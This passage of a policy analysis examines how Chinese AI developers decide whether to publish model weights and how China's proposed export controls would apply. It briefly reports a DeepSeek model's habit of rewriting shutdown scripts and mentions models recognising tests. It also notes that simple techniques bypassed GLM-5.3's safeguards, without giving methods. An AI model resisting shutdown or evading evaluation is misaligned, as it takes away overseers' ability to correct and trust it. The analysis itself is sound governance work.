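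The next step is to compare GLM-5.3 with existing models. Mythos 5 did about as well on CyberGym, but it is closed and has working safeguards, so an attacker could not use it as a substitute. The better comparison is with models whose weights were already public, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had scored 32% on ExploitBench in the British and American tests a month earlier. GLM-5.3's score comes from a different tester, but the gap is large enough to suggest that publishing its weights would add real risk, so it belonged at least in the yellow zone.

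Z.ai did roughly what the guide now recommends for that zone. It cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but a downloaded copy keeps only the effects of the training.

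GLM-5.3's weights were public by late September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the findings, but they also cite CAISI, which had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

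Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of good practice, although Z.ai helped to write the guide and was describing its own conduct. They do not say which zone the model was in or what the evaluations found. The delay gave defenders time to find and repair flaws, but it did not make the model less capable. The guide does not specify what result short of a red line should lead a company to end a staged release without publishing the weights, so a company can treat the yellow zone as a waiting period. A stricter reviewer could also have argued that the model belonged in the red zone, because a model that builds complete exploits unaided is close to what a red line for cyberattacks is meant to prevent.

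### What the industry commitments require

Chinese companies had made broader promises before either version of the framework appeared. In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at the state research institute CAICT, published its AI Safety Commitments. According to China Daily, 17 companies made these commitments. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai).

In July 2025, CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association launched an expanded version with new material on frontier risks and international cooperation. In its seven commitments, companies promise to set up safety teams, test models with simulated attacks before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, study frontier risks, and cooperate internationally.

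The first commitment covers open release in half a sentence. In the official English, companies "adopt appropriate security and safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese wording (开源时采取相应的安全措施) is closer to "take corresponding safety measures when open-sourcing", which makes it clearer that the duty applies at release. Neither version specifies which measures are appropriate for weights the company will no longer control.

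Under the same commitment, each company is meant to define its own "realistic" risk baselines. The testing commitment emphasises reasoning, decision-making and applications such as education, medicine and finance. Hacking and weapons could come under a separate commitment to assess and prevent abuse in "frontier fields", but the text does not name them. A company could find before release that its model gives useful help with a weapon, publish the weights with a warning, and still argue that it had kept its commitments.

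CAICT said in 2025 that it would work with the signatories through disclosure, testing and verification. The commitments include no penalties, and outside checking still seems far from routine. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) calls for coordinated verification so that people can check safety commitments, compare them and follow them over time. Its contributors include staff from institutions that made or organised the commitments, namely CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax.

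The same report recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous abilities, set thresholds before deployment, and keep the option of rolling back or shutting down the system. A developer that publishes weights cannot keep that option. The report calls for better ways to detect risks in open models and trace who is responsible, but it does not conclude that such weights should stay private.

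Public evidence of testing before release is scarce. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (October 2026), an article on Chinese AI from the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Companies may have tested more models privately, but outsiders cannot check that.

### Zhipu's promise in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The commitments are more demanding than the Chinese industry's promises. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep the risks below them, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not. It also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

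The Seoul text has no separate rule for open release. It lists security controls for "unreleased model weights" among the possible protections, but these are meant to prevent theft. The promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous should still cover publishing its weights, since publication lets anyone deploy it.

Zhipu (Z.ai) does not appear to have published the framework on time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve published company policies, none from a Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies and names a framework for each of the five American ones but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai still had no framework for GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. The guide it wrote with Concordia AI comes closest to fulfilling the promise, but it advises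 developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to its own thresholds.

Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments, so pressure on the signatories comes mainly from outside graders and journalists. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing overall grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. xAI and Mistral had both signed the commitments, so weak follow-through is not limited to China.

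### Would any of these texts have stopped a release?

The industry commitments would not have stopped any release, because they contain no threshold that a model could exceed. The Seoul commitments could have stopped a Zhipu release, but only if Zhipu had set its thresholds and a model had crossed them. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the company could show that GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 violated the Seoul commitments.

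Version 1.0 of the framework would probably not have blocked the release of the models available when it appeared. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found no model in the red zone but put most in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. Under the 2026 guide, an open-weight model with that result should have had a staged or restricted release. Either the warning line for persuasion is too sensitive to guide release decisions, or ordinary practice was much laxer than the guide now recommends.

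Kimi K3 is a clearer case for delay. The model is good at hacking, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within about eleven days of launching the hosted version. Under the guide, Moonshot should first have tested a version retrained for hacking, given auditors full access and widened access gradually, which would have been hard to do well in that time.

GLM-5.3 is the only one of these releases that the guide might have stopped altogether, and only if the red line for cyberattacks were read strictly. Z.ai would have interpreted the red line itself. An outside auditor could have disagreed but, because the guidance is voluntary, could not have forced Z.ai to keep the weights private.

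## How do DeepSeek and other Chinese developers decide which weights to publish?

DeepSeek compares each new model with its rivals' models in four areas of risk. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its ordinary checks if a stronger open model already exists in every area. It demands more evidence as a model approaches or overtakes the best closed models. Moonshot and Tencent have instead tried to limit their models' hacking skills during training. Alibaba has kept the weights of its newest flagship private, perhaps for commercial reasons. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax appears to have published a rule for deciding.

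DeepSeek described its approach to publishing weights on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk, its term for severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models. The summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) by the Shanghai news outlet 观察者网, which worked from copies saved by social media users. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may still follow the policy, but outsiders will find it harder to hold the company to a document it no longer displays.

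### Separate approvals for hosting and publishing

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek considers whether a model could carry them out on a large scale. In chemistry and biology, it considers whether a model makes any step towards a weapon easier, from design to release. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions have major consequences. None of the four areas covers nuclear weapons or missiles, which TC260's Frameworks group with chemical and biological weapons.

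DeepSeek defines loss of control broadly, to include deception, self-replication, seeking power, resisting changes to existing goals, and creating or improving AI systems without human direction (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

In each area, testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. The last judgment depends on how people will access the model. Suppose a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent in one conversation out of a hundred. A filter on DeepSeek's website could catch most of those answers, so the hosted service might pass. But DeepSeek doesn't count the filter when it assesses the weights, so the same model might fail.

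DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately. Before it publishes any model, it tests the model without the hosted service's guardrails. Liu adds that the company thinks risk depends partly on the resources a model can use and the setting in which it runs. DeepSeek controls both on its own servers, but loses that control once someone downloads the model.

A test without guardrails shows how the weights behave when DeepSeek publishes them, but not what they can do after someone has retrained them for harm. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the most detailed press account of the policy, does not list retraining among the conditions for release, which is a significant omission.

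### What each tier requires

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers in each area, regardless of overall benchmark rankings.

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment, including a test without guardrails |
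| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

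The red-line analysis adds a standard that does not depend on competitors. DeepSeek assesses how close the model comes to five types of red line, which are based on the framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, how much the release adds to existing risk, and how much risk accumulates over successive releases.

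If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release. According to ifeng Tech, a Chinese technology news site, it can instead pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers protective measures that still work after publication. Filtering the training data does this much better than training the model to refuse. Some of its other measures for open weights are weaker. It will publish a model card (a document describing the model and its limits), watch for public reports of problems, and rely on licence and acceptable-use terms that forbid the harms in all four areas. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter them for any purpose. To forbid those harms, the company would have to add restrictions or choose another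 licence, and criminals would ignore the terms in either case.

### One model, four assessments

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and wants to publish the weights. Its testers score the model and competing models from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. The numbers are invented, and DeepSeek's experts would consider more kinds of evidence.

| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Best closed model | Tier |
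|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 58 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 71 | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 45 | 50 | L1 |

The new model's average score is 52, below the open models' 54.5. If DeepSeek used averages, it could treat the model as L1 and skip the extra analysis. The policy instead assesses each area separately, which is a clear strength because it reveals that the model is unusually good at manipulating people.

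DeepSeek cannot publish a model's chemistry capabilities and withhold its manipulation capabilities, because both are in the same weights, so the strictest tier that applies to any capability applies to the whole model. To publish the weights, the company has to show that the model stays well short of the red line for manipulation, perhaps because it can write persuasive messages but cannot run a campaign across thousands of accounts. The company also has to meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks. Until then, it could offer the model on its website if its filters work well enough.

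Suppose a rival publishes an open model that scores 68 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model still scores 62, but it is now weaker than the strongest open model, so it drops from L2 to L1 in that area. A month later, an American company launches a closed model that scores 78 for manipulation, and DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L2 in that area, even though its weights have not changed. DeepSeek still needs the committee's approval, but it no longer has to demonstrate a safety margin.

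### Should competitors set the threshold?

Comparing a model with what people can already download is a reasonable way to judge its marginal risk, but the rule makes DeepSeek's caution depend partly on its least careful competitor. If another company publishes a dangerous model after a few days of testing, DeepSeek may then publish a nearly equal one without a red-line analysis. It can also avoid the stricter conditions by waiting for a competitor to publish first. DeepSeek's estimate of accumulated risk could reveal the problem, and the company can still stop an L1 release that it considers unacceptable. But L1 releases do not need the committee's approval, so the staff doing the ordinary assessment would have to report the problem.

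The comparison with closed models has a different weakness, because a closed model with working safeguards can't replace downloaded weights for a criminal. In the hypothetical example, the American launch relaxed the conditions for publication, but DeepSeek's weights remained just as useful to a criminal. DeepSeek could correct this by requiring a safety margin whenever a model comes close to a red line, whatever its competitors have done.

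The tiers can also overlap. If the best open model surpasses the best closed one in some area, a new model that falls between them is weaker than the strongest open model but stronger than the best closed one, so it meets the definitions of both L1 and L3. This is plausible, since GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of software vulnerabilities. The stricter tier would be the sensible choice, because the closed model's developer can still filter and monitor its use.

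### Expert judgement and private margins

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. This is defensible because tests go out of date quickly and developers can train models to do well on a particular test. Experts can also consider signs that a model recognised it was being tested. But without a fixed limit, it is hard to tell whether the experts applied the same standard to two models or relaxed it because a launch date was near.

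Even the comparison with closed models involves judgement, because DeepSeek normally uses those models through services whose filters may hide some of their capabilities. If DeepSeek underestimated the closed frontier as a result, the error would be on the safe side, because it would classify its own models as L3 sooner.

The size of a "sufficient" safety margin is harder to define. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. One expert could call that a comfortable margin because the model usually failed, while another could point out that an attacker would try ten times. 程 says the policy's real tests include how safety margins are measured, whether DeepSeek keeps testing models without guardrails, and whether it can respond to warning signs after a release.

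DeepSeek records its safety margins internally and does not promise to publish the full analysis. Publishing every detail could help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable. The company promises that each model card will name the risks it assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it approved the release. Readers could check whether the explanation makes sense, but not whether the margin is as large as DeepSeek believes. An independent reviewer could check the margin by examining the full analysis in confidence. DeepSeek has already let Concordia AI test V4 Pro and publish the results without interference, so allowing a confidential review would be a modest further step.

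The AI ethics committee, which approves the publication of L2 and L3 weights, has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, including a chair and two vice-chairs. It also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports of serious incidents. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

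Staff who know the model well can ask better questions than outsiders, and DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. But every regular member of the committee works for DeepSeek, which gains users when it publishes a strong model. Liu doubts that AI companies will always enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. A permanent outside member who could publish a dissent would make the committee more credible, and would do DeepSeek little harm if its decisions are sound.

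### Is DeepSeek retreating from open weights?

The policy quickly led some developers to worry that DeepSeek would stop publishing its models. 观察者网 responds that the document opens by restating the company's commitment to open weights, and interprets the policy as setting a safety boundary rather than simply tightening restrictions.

DeepSeek cites the familiar benefits of open weights for research, transparency and control over data. It also argues that people who can customise their defences depend less on any single point of failure. These benefits are real, but they are strongest for capable models, which the policy is most likely to hold back. ChinaTechNews warns that users abroad may get only older or less risky weights while DeepSeek offers its best models solely as a hosted service.

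For now, the policy would probably restrict very little. Concordia AI judged that the August version of V4 Pro had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open-weight models in every area. It would probably have been rated L1 in all of them, so DeepSeek could have published it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The model's habit of rewriting shutdown scripts would not necessarily have raised its tier, because the tiers depend mainly on what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The habit would have had to be caught in the ordinary assessment.

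The policy will have more effect if DeepSeek regains the lead among open developers. Its next flagship could then be an L2 model in at least one area, and the public would see for the first time whether the committee is willing to delay a popular release.

### Moonshot and Tencent limit what their models learn

Moonshot has focused on changing the model itself. It removed cyber-related data and practice tasks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general programming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot launched the hosted model in late October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Raschka's early December comparison lists it as an open-weight model.

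The reduction is larger than it first appears, because the share of the test that the model fails doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro remains far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%. General programming skill carries over to hacking, and someone with the weights could also train the model on hacking material. Moonshot could find out how durable the reduction is by training the model on such material itself and repeating the test.

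Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, as the word "absolute" suggests, Moonshot could publish the best open hacking model in the world as long as a closed one was better. Under DeepSeek's policy, the same model would be L2 and need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Moonshot's statement also doesn't cover biology or loss of control. But Moonshot has already given up some performance for safety, while DeepSeek's policy is only days old.

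Moonshot also justifies publishing on security grounds, saying that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking skill is useful for such inspections, but attackers can use it too.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, launched on 4 November. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company restricted the model's cybersecurity training to "defensive" content. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the Reuters story, says Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but trained Hy4 to find software flaws and help repair them. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it.

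Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking, and concluded that it would not make harmful biological experiments much easier. The company planned to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests. Publishing the report first would be better, because outside researchers could then object before anyone downloads the model.

### Why has Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private?

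Alibaba has recently published the weights of some models and withheld those of another. In August 2026, it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. According to Xinhua, this was the first time the company had opened a model from its top "Max" class. In mid-November, it launched Qwen4-Max without the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). By early December, it had opened a much smaller model from the same generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode.

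Safety is one possible reason. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba, like Tencent, recently announced measures to reduce its advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it also rivals them at hacking, DeepSeek's policy would put it in L3. But Alibaba's claim doesn't establish this, because a model can excel at general tasks without leading in any of the four areas of risk.

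Commercial reasons would explain the decision at least as well. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 brief by Meinhardt and Nong, found that Chinese companies were trying various ways to make money from open-weight models, but that it was uncertain whether these would last. Alibaba can charge everyone who uses Qwen4-Max while it alone hosts the model. It also kept its Max models private in the period before August, when safety was a less prominent concern. On that record, keeping Qwen4-Max private is a return to Alibaba's usual practice, and releasing Qwen3.8-Max's weights was the exception. Publishing a small model's weights while selling access to a large model makes business sense whether or not the large one is dangerous.

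Alibaba may also just be slower this time. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max shortly after launching the model, so a delay of a few weeks does not prove that the weights of Qwen4-Max will stay private. If Alibaba reduces the new model's hacking ability and then publishes the weights, safety probably played a part in the delay. If it publishes tests that show little danger but still withholds the weights, the reason is more likely to be commercial.

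### Developers without a published policy

Z.ai does not appear to have published a policy on which weights it will release, although it has one of the best records in practice. It let security partners examine GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights and helped write a guide for other developers, but neither step commits it to allow the same review of its next model. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as encouraging companies to identify red lines. DeepSeek was not among the first signatories, but its policy comes closer to that aim than anything Z.ai has published about its own models.

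MiniMax does not appear to have a published release policy either. It launched a new flagship, M4, in early December, so customers now have reason to ask how it would decide whether a model was too dangerous to publish.

A company without a public policy may still have an internal one. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without disclosing what it tested or when. Experts attributed such discretion to Beijing's wariness about AI threats and to companies' fear of damaging market confidence. Z.ai and MiniMax may have similar reasons to keep their rules private. But customers and regulators cannot rely on unpublished rules, and competitors cannot copy them.

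## Do China's proposed export controls restrict open releases?

China's proposed export controls would require companies to get a licence before publishing the weights of their largest or highest-ranked models, but the government says it will grant these licences almost automatically. The controls would not cover models that are already public. The proposal would also ban exports of a few technologies, including AI that generates malicious code, but officials haven't explained how that ban would apply to an open model with strong hacking skills. Meanwhile, companies must register certain exports in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax did so in October 2026 and then completed open releases.

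### One announcement, two measures

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It contains a rule already in force and a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of these technologies concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

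Since 16 October, companies have already had to register on the ministry's online system before exporting any technology listed in the draft. This requirement also covers exports they had begun but not finished by that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer based on the ministry's documents, stresses that registration is not a licence, since companies report their plans rather than ask for permission.

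The catalogue has two categories, which the ministry explained during an earlier revision, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. Companies may not export "prohibited" technology, and they need a licence to export "restricted" technology. They may freely export anything outside the catalogue, although they still register the contract, a routine step separate from the new registration. Across the three fields, the draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26.

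An automatic licence is a quicker kind of permission to export restricted technology. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says the licence would basically let companies export as soon as they file (即报即出). Open-sourcing AI technology qualifies, as do several other activities, such as joint research using foreign resources and running a company's own computing centre abroad. The spokesperson does not say whether officials could refuse an automatic licence, or on what grounds.

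### Which models would need a licence?

An annex to the announcement sets the thresholds. Token Runner went through it item by item and found that a model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

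The Chinese magazine 南风窗 gives the same figures in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). Some social media posts mistakenly write the first threshold as "10e26". Because "e26" means "times 10^26", that equals 10^27, ten times the real figure.

The usual way to estimate training compute is to multiply 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token, which in most large Chinese models are a small share of the total. DeepSeek published both numbers for V3, the model from which it built R1. V3 has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

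6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3% of the real threshold and 0.3% of the mistaken one.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses the same share of them for each token as V3 does, it has about 154 billion active parameters. It would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, seven times as many as V3, to reach 10^26 operations. The formula leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model improves by trial and error, so the total would be somewhat higher, but Kimi K3 could still easily fall below the compute threshold.

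A model with more than 2 trillion parameters would need a licence anyway, so overstating the training-compute threshold tenfold makes little difference for the biggest Chinese models. It matters for a smaller model that a company trains for an unusually long time. For example, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is restricted under the real threshold, but under the mistaken one it would be restricted only if it ranked in the top ten.

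南风窗 names four models that meet at least one condition:

| Model | Parameters | Condition it meets | Are the weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Size | Yes |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes |

The ministry has not named any models itself. The ranking condition is the hardest to apply, since different evaluations rank models differently and a company could choose the evaluation that suits it. The condition also depends on competitors, as the tiers in DeepSeek's own release policy do. A model ranked tenth needs a licence today but might not next month if a rival launches a better one and the tenth-ranked model is below the other two thresholds.

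A smaller model can also be restricted because of its training data. The draft restricts models trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service, and it prohibits those trained on "core data", a more sensitive class. These rules apply regardless of model size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Outsiders can count a published model's parameters but usually cannot tell whether its developer used sensitive data, so officials would have to rely on the company's records.

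Agents have thresholds of their own. According to 南风窗, the draft restricts technology that can do any of the following, provided it also meets set rates of accuracy or success:

- break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps
- coordinate at least 60 agents at once
- choose among at least 200 outside tools

An advanced agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work moves into the prohibited category. The thresholds could therefore affect developers who publish agent software, even without a large model.

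### How would the draft treat open weights?

The proposed controls do not cover technology that has already "entered the public domain" through open-source release or academic papers. "Public domain" (公共领域) here means publicly available, even if the developer still holds the copyright. The current weights of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro qualify, so people abroad can keep using them.

The exclusion does not cover future releases. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site Caixin, also says that models already released are exempt and that future open releases can get automatic licences. A company that publishes one restricted model in November and a retrained version in February would presumably need a licence for the retrained version, because its weights were not public before. It is less clear whether another Chinese company would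 need a licence to publish a fine-tuned version of the first model, since most of that technology is already public but the altered weights are new.

The spokesperson's answers imply the following treatment for a restricted model:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
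| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices abroad | Outside the controls |
| Continues to share weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells ownership of the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

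The spokesperson said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. API access, the most commercially important way of selling AI abroad, is exempt because the weights stay with the company. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the exemption could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight of sensitive transfers.

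Oddly, the draft can be stricter about supplying a model to one known customer than about publishing it for anyone to download. Suppose a hospital in Singapore wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers to keep patient records private. If the developer installs unpublished weights there, it needs an ordinary licence, and officials can examine the customer. If the developer publishes the same weights, it gets an automatic licence, and anyone can download them, including the hospital or a criminal gang.

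The immediate burden on developers of open models would be small. They would have to file before publishing, which would tell officials about each major release in advance. But the government would also have a legal procedure it could tighten later. In a Straits Times opinion piece, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of models now but is making clear that it can.

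### Is uploading weights an export?

The registration rule does not mention uploading. A company must register in four situations: when it transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad, when it licenses technology in China for use abroad, when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, and when the ministry specifically tells it to. Unless the ministry has done so, publishing weights could require registration only if it counts as licensing technology for use abroad.

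There is a fairly strong case that open-sourcing a model counts as an export. Developers usually publish weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, including people abroad. The spokesperson also lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that will get automatic licences, which implies that the ministry regards it as an export.

On the other hand, the registration form was clearly designed for business deals. The Ministry of Commerce asks for the recipient's details, the destination country or region, the intended use and the expected value of the export. A developer who uploads a free model could enter zero for the value, but doesn't know who will download the model, where they live or what they will do with it. A lawyer could argue that the ministry had only identifiable foreign customers in mind.

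Two companies have acted as though uploading does count. On 22 October, six days after the duty began, the state-media outlet Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models under Announcement No. 48. MiniMax's statement is better evidence than the Yuyuan Tantian report because the company made it to its investors and explicitly connected the registration with open release. The evidence for DeepSeek's registration is the Yuyuan Tantian report, which does not name the models.

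ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the outcome an "approval", which is misleading because the two companies completed a registration and nobody had to approve the models. The article correctly notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

Uploading weights probably counts as licensing technology abroad, at least when the model is on the draft list and people in other countries can download it. A careful developer would register. Using a Chinese download site instead of an American one probably would not remove the duty to register, because foreign users could still get the weights from China. But someone in Germany who downloads the model and posts a copy is not exporting anything from China, so neither the registration rule nor the licences would apply to them.

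Registration gives officials advance notice of a release but does not require a safety test. The main items on the form do not cover whether the developer has tried to retrain the model for harm or how well the model can attack a network, so the ministry could have a complete record of China's strongest open releases and still know little about how dangerous they are.

### Could the ban on malicious code block an open model?

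Automatic licences help only with restricted technology, because exporters cannot get a licence for prohibited technology. Two entries on hacking are therefore especially important for open models. The draft prohibits technology for "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation" (人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术), where mutation means rewriting the code, typically so that security software no longer recognises it. The draft only restricts AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

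Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it could be to tell the restricted and prohibited entries apart. Its ability to find software flaws seems to fit the restricted entry, while its ability to build complete exploits is closer to the prohibited one. GLM-5.3 is outside the controls because it is already public, but its successor will not be public when Z.ai finishes it, so the controls will apply.

The ministry could interpret the prohibited entry narrowly, as a ban on exporting tools built to produce malicious code. General models that are good at hacking could then still be exported. It could also interpret the entry broadly, to cover any model that can produce such code. The narrow interpretation is more likely. Programming skill carries over to hacking, so the broad one could block exports of many of China's best coding models, and the spokesperson has promised that the great majority of AI technologies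 will remain free to export.

One case is difficult even under the narrow interpretation. A security company might fine-tune an open model on attack code so that clients can test their own defences, and then publish the weights. The company's purpose is defensive, but the resulting model is a tool for generating malicious code. If the final catalogue defined the entry by a tool's main purpose, it would protect the original model's developer but probably stop the security company's release. A definition based on a test score could stop the original developer too.

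The spokesperson applied the API exemption to companies that use restricted models to serve people abroad and did not mention prohibited models. It is therefore unclear whether a company whose model was trained on core data could avoid the ban by keeping the weights in China and selling access online.

### Safety, or keeping technology at home?

The ministry's first reason for listing AI technologies is safety, with the stated aim of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The spokesperson warns that people could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could endanger national security and humanity if non-state groups obtained it. In the English version, Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry also mentions "losing control over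 technologies and their improper proliferation". That phrase covers all three fields, including solar panels, so it must mean technology reaching the wrong hands, which is a broader idea than an AI system that people cannot shut down.

These reasons are convincing for the malicious-code entry but explain much less about the other entries. The list includes advanced chip packaging and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and few criminal groups could use either. The draft also covers methods for making polysilicon and solar cells, which are valuable mainly because Chinese companies lead the industry.

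The catalogue has served that purpose before. A July 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation with a short introduction, describes this as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in these technologies.

Chinese commentators are open about the commercial motive. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, who says updating the catalogue helps keep advanced Chinese technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others. Unnamed analysts in the same article want to prevent the "outflow of core technologies".

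The drafting history supports the same reading. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* says the Ministry of Commerce consulted leading companies on how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and star start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), summarising a July Financial Times report, also describes the proposals as a way to protect strategically important technology.

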